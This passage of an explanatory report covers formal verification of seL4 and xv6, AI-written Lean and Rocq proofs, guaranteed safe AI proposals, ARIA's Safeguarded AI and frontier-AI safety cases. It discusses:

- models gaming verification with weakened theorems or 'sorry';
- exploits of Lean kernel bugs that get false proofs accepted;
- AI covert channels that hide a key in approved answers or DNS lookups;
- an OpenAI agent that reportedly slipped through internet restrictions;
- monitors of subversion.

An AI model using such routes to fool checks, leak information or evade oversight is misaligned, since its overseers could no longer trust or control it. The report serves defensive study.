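seL4 remains hard to adopt because it provides no file system, networking or device drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" and reports that most successful deployments so far needed either close help from its creators or several graduates of their university. LionsOS and other new systems supply the missing services. Most of the components in one LionsOS design for a shop till have fewer than 500 lines, and early experiments suggest that automatic tools can verify components of this size. A buyer also has to check which version a product contains, since a car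 or server that runs the kernel on several cores falls outside the theorem.

Cars also need a guarantee that less important programs will not delay the brakes. A newer version of seL4 can limit each program's processor time, for example to 2 microseconds in every 10. In 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the original verification, completed the proof that this version's C code matches its specification on RISC-V. Proofcraft will adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm under PROVERS, a current DARPA programme that aims to let ordinary software engineers use formal methods and repair proofs as their products change.

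## Proofs written by AI and the cost of verification

Specialists spent about 20 person-years proving seL4 correct, and a shortage of such people had held back code proofs since the 1970s. Large language models can now write many of these proofs. They often make mistakes, but mistakes do less harm in a proof than elsewhere because a computer can check the proof regardless of who wrote it.

### Why the author need not be reliable

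Lean is a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems about their programs. Here is the earlier program that labels a merged file, now written in Lean.

```
def mergeLabel (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if b ≤ a then a else b

theorem mergeLabel_correct (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ mergeLabel a b ∧ b ≤ mergeLabel a b ∧
    (mergeLabel a b = a ∨ mergeLabel a b = b) := by
  unfold mergeLabel
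  split <;> omega
```

The first two lines are the program. The theorem is the same specification as before, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". Everything after `by` is the proof. It replaces the program's name with its text, splits the problem into the two branches of the `if`, and applies `omega`, a procedure for whole-number arithmetic, to each branch.

`omega` is complicated and could contain a bug. But it has to produce a complete proof in which every step follows one of Lean's basic rules, and a much smaller program, Lean's kernel, checks each step. Suppose an AI system swaps the two branches, so that the program returns the lower label. The theorem is then false, and a correct kernel will reject every attempt to prove it. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) likewise argues that proofs in Rocq, the prover formerly called Coq and used for CompCert, can be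 trusted because the trusted computing base for checking them is small.

Somebody still has to read the theorem and check that the AI didn't prove an easier one instead. A model can use Lean's `sorry` command, which stands in for a missing proof, or it can weaken the statement. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) used automatic checks to block both. A tool described in *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) isolates each machine-written proof from the rest of the file and then tries to derive the original theorem from it. If the model proved something weaker, the derivation fails.

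### Mathematics and software

AI systems have gone furthest in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. According to OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding all ten results cost roughly $2,000, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each. In October 2026 OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs.

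This is impressive, but it is weak evidence about operating systems. A mathematical conjecture never changes, and it can often be stated in a few lines using long-established terms. A theorem about a kernel depends on many definitions that exist only in that kernel's project. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains that such theorems often have the form {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, meaning that if *P* holds before program *C* runs, *Q* holds afterwards. Developers build their own collections of lemmas and proof methods to prove them.

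AI models have done worse on seL4's own theorems than on standard mathematical problems. By 2025 the best system had proved 99.6 percent of miniF2F, a standard set of such problems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on parts of the seL4 proof and tested it on 660 theorems whose proofs they had held back. It proved 341 of them (52 percent) when allowed 256 attempts at each, and 37 percent when allowed five. It proved 13 of 46 theorems about whether the C code matches the specification.

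The researchers also gave the model the definitions and lemmas that the human proof of each theorem had used, and finding those is a large part of the work. In one group of 105 theorems, the original model proved one with neither the special training nor the supplied lemmas, and 57 with both. Across the whole test, the successful proofs were short, with 670 steps in total, or about two each. The model was filling small gaps in a plan that people had taken years to work out. A larger model would probably fill more of them, but the test gives little evidence of whether any model could have produced the plan.

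### From small programs to a kernel

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine general-purpose models a formal specification and asked for both a program and a proof. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the error messages between tries, with no human help.

| Language | Best single model | Its success rate | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 82% |
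| Verus, for Rust programs | GPT-5 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 18% | 27% |

Dafny and Verus leave much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, so the model has less to write. But the user has to trust a larger checker, which includes the solver and the software that translates the program for it, whereas a Lean user has to trust only Lean's kernel. Most tasks took fewer than 100 lines, and longer solutions failed more often. These results come from 2025 models, and success rates were rising fast. On an older set of Dafny programs that lacked only their proofs, the best single model's success rate rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent about a year later.

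Large projects pose an additional problem because a proof in one file relies on definitions and lemmas in many others. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tested AI on 500 theorems from existing Lean projects and found only modest success, which fell as dependency chains got deeper. Supplying the relevant material helped but left many theorems unproved. *Vero* (2026) asked AI agents to write programs and proofs for 43 multi-file projects, and concluded that they were weak at organising a whole project, not at proving individual steps.

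People can organise the proof for an AI. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, guided an AI coding assistant through the proof of one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq programs. The assistant produced about 6,000 lines of proof in days, while experts had needed months for a closely related stage. The comparison favours the assistant, because it could adapt the experts' techniques, and they too would have been faster on a second proof.

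The largest example is a proof about xv6, a small kernel that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes the proof, which covers all 6,657 lines of the kernel's C and assembly code and was written with extensive help from Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Xv6 was not designed for verification, but the researchers made only minor changes to it, including some bug fixes. At the 1987 estimate of two to six lines a day, one specialist would have needed 5 to 15 years. The part of the work that used Claude Code took at most about a year and a half, since the tool did not exist before February 2025.

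The researchers planned the proof in detail, worked closely on the intermediate specifications, and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. They did not have to read the proof itself, which has 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for every line of the kernel. The seL4 proof of 2009 had about 23 lines for every line of its kernel. The ratio for xv6 is higher partly because that theorem also covers assembly code, the hardware and a program running on top of the kernel.

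AI agents have needed less help with a program that does one well-understood job. Ten of them translated zlib, a common compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that the result passed the library's tests. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the theorems and had a Claude agent attack the program with fuzzers. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. It found a buffer overflow in the supporting code that every Lean program uses, and a 156-byte file that crashed the unverified archive reader.

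Labour is therefore much less of a constraint than it was for programs of up to about 100 lines that come with a specification. For a compiler stage or a kernel of several thousand lines, AI can write much of the proof while experts plan and supervise. None of these projects comes near SCOMP's 20,000 lines of trusted code, let alone the size of a commercial operating system.

### Specifications that are too weak

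The theorem about zlib is weaker than it looks, because it does not require the program to compress anything. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The library's tests exclude such a compressor.

Here is a more extreme case. A user wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and removes duplicates, and an AI system writes this:

```
def sortUnique (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

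theorem sortUnique_correct (l : List Nat) :
    (sortUnique l).Pairwise (· < ·) ∧
    ∀ x ∈ sortUnique l, x ∈ l := by
  simp [sortUnique]
```

The theorem states that each number in the output is smaller than all the later ones, which rules out duplicates, and that it came from the input. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers that could violate either condition, so the theorem is true and Lean accepts the proof. The specification needs a third condition, that every number in the input appears in the output.

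Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 percent had specifications badly translated from another language. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports that 94.7 percent of the programs in one Dafny collection had no postcondition, the clause that states what the result must be. Dafny can still check that such a program stays within its arrays, but a buyer cannot tell from the word "verified" whether it does its job.

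AI systems do not yet write specifications reliably either. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps capital and small letters. The model's specification covered only small letters and required only that the result be some capital letter, so a program that turned every small letter into Q would pass. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on faulty programs, each with a description of what it should have done. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the description for only about a quarter of the programs. When a faulty program passed verification, it was usually because the model had fitted the specification to the fault, as in 82 percent of such cases with GPT-5.5.

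A careful reader can spot the missing condition for a list of numbers in a minute, but McLean pointed out the equivalent for a secure operating system, System Z, only years after the Bell-LaPadula model appeared.

### Hardware and changing code

A proof about a kernel also needs a mathematical description of the processor, and a proof checker cannot compare that description with the actual chip. The xv6 proof uses a model of RISC-V hardware, so it assumes less than seL4's original proof did.

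When verified code changes, its proofs may need repair, and seL4 showed that even a small change can require a person-year of repairs. AI agents might greatly reduce this work, since nobody minds discarding a machine-written proof and generating another. There is still little evidence for this. *Vero* leaves maintenance to future work, and *VerusWeave* (2026) offers a benchmark for repairing proofs about concurrent Rust programs. Such repairs can also require new assumptions for much of the proof, and finding them is design work that the xv6 researchers still had to do largely themselves.

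### Errors in proof checkers

Provers have bugs too. Lawrence Paulson, the original author of Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list exchange with Schmalz and Mark that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by such a bug, but had seen many spoilt by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties".

Paulson was thinking of people who want their theorems to be true, but an attacker may want a false theorem accepted. An AI system that tries thousands of proofs to get one accepted may also trigger a bug that no honest user would. In July 2026 Lean's developers had to fix two kernel bugs within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could make it accept any theorem, even a false one. Such a program could already do this in cruder ways,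 and comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking suspicious proofs, was not affected.

The second bug was worse, and Ramana Kumar used it, with AI assistance, to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The bug was a mistake in how the kernel handled certain complicated data types, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that it worked even against comparator. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar exploited a different one in it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the false proof passed both the kernel and nanoda. The developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says they pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report.

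A bug outside a proof assistant's kernel can make an invalid proof appear correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in how Lean cuts up strings of text, which made it display a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

The owner of a verified system has more reason to worry about these bugs than a mathematician has, because a false theorem that a kernel leaks no secrets would look like an ordinary success, while everyone could tell that something was wrong with a sudden disproof of Collatz. Several independent checkers help for the same reason as Wheeler's second compiler, because a false proof has to get past all of them. Lean already has at least four, and although Kumar got past two, each extra checker makes the attack harder. When developers fix a checker,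 they can also easily run every old proof through it again, whereas the Orange Book's evaluators would have had to repeat their work by hand.

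## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

As proofs become cheaper, some researchers want to use them to make AI systems safe. They could try to prove:

- something about a trained neural network, for example that small changes to a photograph never change the label it assigns;
- something about the effects of an AI system's actions, for example that its plan for a power grid will not overload a line;
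- something about the ordinary software around the AI system, such as the kernel that confines it.

### Proofs about a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. Training sets the weights. One common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a very small network with two inputs:

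*y* = ReLU(2*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b*).

Suppose that *a* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* between 0.4 and 0.6, and the owner wants a proof that *y* always exceeds 1.7. A tester cannot try every pair of values, but a verifier can calculate with whole ranges:

1. 2*a* is between 1.8 and 2.2, so 2*a* − *b* is at least 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and at most 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8.
2. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
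3. The sum is at least 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 and at most 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4.

The value of *y* always falls between 1.6 and 2.4, but that range is too wide to prove that *y* exceeds 1.7. The claim is still true, because ReLU changes nothing here and so *y* = 2*a* − *b* + *b* = 2*a*, which is between 1.8 and 2.2. The interval method treats the *b* in each term as a separate value, so it uses 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other.

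Better tools keep track of formulas such as 2*a* − *b*, which would settle this example. But when the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative, the tool has to consider two cases, and *n* such ReLUs can produce up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. That allows about 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, but their tool, Reluplex, could rule out nearly all of them without examining them one by one. One property was that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stayed below a set limit when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. In 2020 Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues applied a different method to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but addressed the narrower question of whether small changes to a particular picture could change its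 label.

Language models are much larger. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters, small by current standards, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He maintains a popular software testing tool and describes himself as a supporter of formal verification. He also dismissed proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. That objection is too strong for small networks. In the example, *y* exceeds 1.7 by at least 0.1, and ordinary rounding would change it by less than a millionth. But rounding errors can add up in a model that performs billions of operations, so a proof has to account for them.

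Besides size, another obstacle is that whether a language model's advice will hurt someone depends on who reads it and what they do with it. A proof about the network's inputs and outputs does not cover the reader or what the reader does. For example, it is easy to prove that the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words lie between 0 and 1, but this does not show whether its advice will hurt someone.

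### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a framework for proving things about outcomes. It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which checks the AI system or its outputs against the specification, according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

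Suppose that an AI system heats a chemical tank, which must never exceed 50 degrees. The tank is at 40 degrees. According to the world model, the temperature rises each minute by the amount of heating the AI chooses, give or take 1 degree for everything the model leaves out. The verifier calculates the worst case for two plans:

| Heating in each minute | Highest possible temperatures | Verdict |
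|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2 | 44, 48, 51 | Reject |
| 3, 3, 0 | 44, 48, 49 | Accept |

The verifier does not look inside the AI system, so the system can be arbitrarily large and hard to understand. The world model does not have to predict the temperature exactly, as long as it never underestimates how hot the tank could get. But if a faulty valve adds 5 degrees in a minute, more than the world model allows for, the tank can overheat even though the proof is correct.

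Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an *ε* of 0.1 percent and one step a minute, the guaranteed probability of safety is 94 percent for an hour but only 24 percent for a day. They therefore suggest verifying a system for a limited period, monitoring whether the world still matches the model, and switching to a simpler backup controller if it does not.

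"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" makes a case against relying on tests alone that resembles Schell's complaint about tiger teams. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safety measures within a day. The paper ranks verifiers from 0, for no guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees, and ordinary testing is near the bottom.

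The proposed applications vary widely in difficulty. One is an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust and proves that the new program behaves the same as the old one. Another is a "climate agent" that designs ways to stabilise the climate, and its specification requires a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. A verifier could not check a plan against that specification until somebody defined both terms mathematically.

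### Proof as the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. They argued that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, while people can check proofs with little computation. They also argued that if nobody has proved a system safe, a hostile AI will probably find a vulnerability in it.

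In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs attached. A worldwide industry standard would then require powerful hardware, including DNA synthesis machines, drones and the processors that run AI, to run only programs with valid proofs. They expected that these programs would generally not be neural networks, whose workings they considered too messy to verify.

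The bugs found in Lean weaken the first step of this argument, because a hostile AI system could look for others and use them to pass off a false theorem as proved. A claim that something is "provably impossible" also depends on the accuracy of somebody's description of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

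Hatfield-Dodds doubted that ordinary programs could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro grant that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program. They hope that researchers will learn to extract the algorithms from trained networks. This would be an enormous task for a large language model. The 2024 framework avoids this problem by letting the developer keep the network and verify its outputs.

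### The critics and the replies

Andrew Dickson wrote the most detailed critique of these proposals. Nora Ammann, a contributor to the 2024 framework, answered him and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to a simplified model, not the world. The engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander obtained a guarantee about its onboard software, but that guarantee did not cover the landing or a defective transistor in the computer. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world model does not remove the problem, because the developer still has to convince people that the model is accurate. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

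Ammann replies that an incomplete model can still support a guarantee if it is cautious enough, as with the extra degree in the tank example. Every approach to AI safety also depends on assumptions about the world, and with this one they are at least written down for others to inspect. That is an advantage, but it helps less with assumptions that nobody thought of.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more boldly that if AI systems capable of seriously threatening humanity are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too, because such systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. But to cause a disaster, an AI system needs to understand only one weakness well enough to exploit it, whereas the verifier's model has to cover every weakness that matters. Schell had made the same point about attackers and operating systems.

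Dickson also complained that advocates promise failure rates of zero, and that any real guarantee would last only a short time. Ammann answers that a verifier can prove an upper limit, such as a 1 percent chance of overheating. That fairly describes the 2024 framework, though Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of making violations physically impossible. On the second complaint, she describes a design in which the verifier only has to prove that a trusted backup controller could still rescue the system after the AI's next couple of steps. If the proof fails, the backup takes over. This works for a tank that can cool down, but if an AI system has just published a dangerous recipe, there may be no backup that can reverse the harm.

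The disagreement is sharpest over DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted synthesis machines to require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds called this a demand for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not even know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Ammann proposes a cautious test that would not require simulating a whole body. A computer would check whether any protein encoded by a virus's genes could attach to a protein on the surface of human cells and let the virus in. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. She accepts that the test would also block some useful gene therapies and cannot yet be carried out.

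Her test would make the problem much smaller, but it covers only one kind of harm. A toxin can kill without infecting anybody, and a virus that infects only wheat could cause a famine. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest goal, a machine that provably cannot make any pathogen on a list of known ones. Engineers could build that much sooner, and its owner would know that it offers no protection against other pathogens.

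Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with world models and specifications, at least until AI systems were so advanced that the help came too late. Ammann thought AI assistants would soon help experts write models, while people checked the results. AI has since become much better at proofs, as both expected. The evidence on specifications favours Dickson so far, since AI models still write them unreliably.

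Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is to the hope of avoiding dangerous AI agents by building only tools. Someone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and automatically carrying out the answer. The framework addresses this by requiring every action to pass the verifier, but that does not stop someone from running the same tool without one.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. She does not consider it promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds, like Dalrymple and colleagues, wants formal verification to be one method among several. The critics' objections are strong against a promise to make AI in general provably safe, but much weaker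 against a proof about a chemical tank.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple tried out the framework at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. His £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could manage systems such as power grids and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. ARIA (2025) offered £18 million to a single organisation for the machine learning the gatekeeper needed.

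ARIA then abandoned much of this plan. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives the reason that general-purpose frontier models were improving so fast that there was little point in training a specialised one. By May 2026 Ammann had taken over as director and Dalrymple had become an adviser. That month she set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million went to software that helps AI agents write, store and check proofs. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely".

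ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, which events had since ruled out. A gatekeeper does not protect against someone who runs an equally capable model without it.

The programme set out to prove that AI systems act safely, but it now concentrates on cybersecurity and mainly uses AI systems to prove that other software is secure. It will end in late 2027. In a call for proposals that closed in July 2026, the programme sought some teams to verify the most ambitious security-critical components they could, and others to attack them. This resembles DARPA's HACMS programme, one of whose managers, Kathleen Fisher, now runs ARIA. Physical systems remain a later goal, and some of the first projects continue, including one on supplies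 of medicines.

### What verified software could cover now

The new plan has the advantage that people have already verified some of the components an AI developer needs. Ammann's targets include kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. The table adds two simple gates that a developer could put between an AI system and the outside world.

| Component | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
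|---|---|---|
| Kernel | An AI agent's programs cannot read or change another partition's memory | Timing channels, and harmful messages through approved connections |
| Compiler | The compiled program does only what its source allows | Mistakes in the source |
| Cryptographic library | The code carries out the encryption method correctly | Stolen keys |
| Gate for an agent's requests | Every request that passes is of an approved type | Harm from an approved request |
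| Controller of a DNA synthesiser | The machine never makes a sequence on a banned list | Dangerous sequences that nobody has listed |

Both gates could be small programs with short specifications, and AI systems already write proofs for such programs fairly well. The kernel is harder to use because large models run on servers with many cores and on graphics processors that need direct memory access, and seL4's proofs cover neither. A developer could instead put the gate on a small separate computer and make that computer the model's only connection to the outside. The proof would then cover the gate, and nobody would have to verify the server.

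Hatfield-Dodds supports this kind of work but does not consider it a substitute for research on the AI systems themselves. A gate that lets an agent send email cannot check whether a message is honest. Verified software can limit which files, machines and accounts an AI system reaches, but the developer still needs another reason to trust what the system does with them.

### How far the Orange Book comparison holds

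A gatekeeper is a reference monitor for actions in the world, so it should meet the three requirements that Anderson's panel set in 1972. Engineers have a reasonable chance of making it tamper-proof. It can check every action only if nobody can run the AI system without it, and ARIA no longer expects that condition to hold.

The third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to analyse completely, is the hardest to meet. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker of only 300 lines, but the guarantee also depends on the world model and the specification, so both belong to the trusted computing base. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A model of a chemical tank can be very small, but a model of human physiology or the economy would be larger than any kernel and too large for anyone to check completely.

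**Is there an agreed definition of safety?** Bell and LaPadula could base their definition of security on the military's existing rules for paper documents, but System Z still satisfied that definition while protecting nothing. AI developers have no comparable set of rules for defining harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague term with disputed borderline cases, and warn that a measurable substitute may stop tracking real harm once a capable AI system optimises for it. They want the public to help decide which risks are acceptable, and the Safeguarded AI programme includes research on how to do that. Safety is much easier to define for particular machines, because engineers can usually agree, for example, on the temperature at which a tank becomes dangerous.

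An AI system could create the equivalent of a covert channel by hiding a message in answers that the verifier approves. If it plans deliveries and has 1,024 safe schedules to choose from each day, each choice can carry 10 bits, so it could pass a 56-bit key to an accomplice in six days. Ammann suggests accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI system could then either give that answer or refuse, which carries at most one bit, and the key would take 56 days. Like the Orange Book's limits, this slows the leak without stopping it. It also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to write a rule that singles out one schedule and the AI has to prove that no other schedule satisfies it. She would settle for a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

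The military could try to prevent all communication from Secret programs to Unclassified ones. The owner of an AI system cannot do the same, because the system is useless unless its answers reach people and change what they do. The verifier therefore has to separate good influence from bad, which brings back the problem of defining harm. A capable AI system could also search for new channels, including side effects that the world model omits, whereas a Trojan horse used only the channels its author had thought of.

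In an A1 system, the proof stopped at the design, and the seL4 group later extended it to the compiled kernel. Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. In reply, Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. Her 2026 plan still lists the question as an open problem for which existing methods need further work. Customers of an internet service cannot inspect the machine at all, but if each output comes with a proof, they can run the proof checker on their own computers without knowing which model produced the output. They still have to trust that the world model describes the equipment that will act on the output.

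A learned system is also built differently from a kernel. The seL4 group linked its specification to the code through an intermediate design. Nobody designs the individual weights of a neural network, so no intermediate design connects them to the network's purpose. If a proof fails, the developer has to retrain the network instead of correcting a line of code. Retraining may change the network's behaviour elsewhere, and it invalidates any earlier proof about the weights.

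The theorem about seL4 covers anything that the people or programs using the kernel might do, so the proof requires no model of them. An AI system that gives medical advice cannot be safe in that sense, because whether the advice helps or harms depends on the patient.

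## Audits and safety cases for frontier AI

Verified software can limit what an AI system can access, but somebody still has to judge whether the whole system is safe enough to train or release. Government evaluators made that kind of judgement about operating systems under the Orange Book. Lawmakers and AI companies are now setting up similar checks for frontier AI, the most capable current models.

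### How a safety case works

Many of these plans borrow the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Suppose that a developer wants to train a model on computers that are cut off from the internet. A very small safety case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
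|---|---|
| Claim | During training, the model cannot send a message to any outside computer. |
| Argument | Every outgoing connection passes through one gate, and the gate blocks everything. |
| Evidence | A survey of the network's connections, a proof about the gate's code, and a report from hired attackers who spent two weeks trying to get a message out and failed. |
| Doubt | The computers ask an outside server to look up internet addresses, and these requests bypass the gate. The model could spell out a message in the names it looks up. |

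If both statements in the argument are true, the claim must be true, so a critic has to find fault with one of them, and this critic has found a fault in the first. The developer can cut off the outside server and keep a list of addresses inside the network, or can openly accept the leak as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call such doubts "defeaters" and want developers to refute or accept every one before they finish the case. They also keep the refuted ones on file so that later reviewers can see which doubts have already been answered.

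The example is realistic. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

A proof can serve as evidence in a safety case, but most evidence is weaker. If attackers spend two weeks trying to break a system and fail, their report establishes only that those attackers failed in that time. Schell made the same complaint about tiger teams.

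### What aircraft engineers would ask of AI developers

Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on safety-critical systems and were among the first to propose structured safety cases, explain how engineers develop a system such as an autopilot. The engineers first describe its surroundings, including weather and failing sensors, and state what it should do. They list the ways it could cause harm, write safety requirements to prevent them, and check that the requirements cover the whole list. They specify the design only after these steps, then build it, verify it and assemble the safety case. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software alone, because the danger depends on where the software runs.

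A general-purpose AI model has no fixed surroundings, so its developer can't easily complete the early steps. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through the full process for a range of representative uses. They would surround a model that nobody understands well enough to verify with simpler guards that engineers can verify. They would also ask how much harm a bad decision to release a model could do before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could undo it. They credit guaranteed safe AI with covering three of their eight steps, but think it neglects listing dangers and checking requirements, where engineers most often fail.

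The required confidence is also very different. Some aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. If a system fails at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*). To rule out a rate of one failure per billion hours with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft makers can't run such a test, so they rely on understanding how the design works. AI developers lack that understanding, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that the tests developers usually run "deliver very low confidence". A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

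### Who sets the criteria and who pays

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

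*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review procedure in OpenAI's training guidelines. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The guidelines cover only training, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before staff can use a model and again before its public release.

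The reviewers all work for OpenAI. The company also signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord. President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord in September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary.

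One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims they will assess:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards;
- demanding tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

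These claims are close to a safety case. The last one matters most because, if monitors can't detect subversion, finding no attempts in the records is very weak evidence that there were none.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but they still have far less. As thezvi points out, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

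Illinois will require such a check. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Skadden says the audit covers compliance with the whole law. DLA Piper (2026) quotes narrower wording that covers only the section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Wilson Sonsini also gives the narrower reading and adds that the auditor must receive unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

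The developer pays the auditor, but according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the fee cannot depend on the result and the two companies can have no other financial ties. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. Carahsoft gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties.

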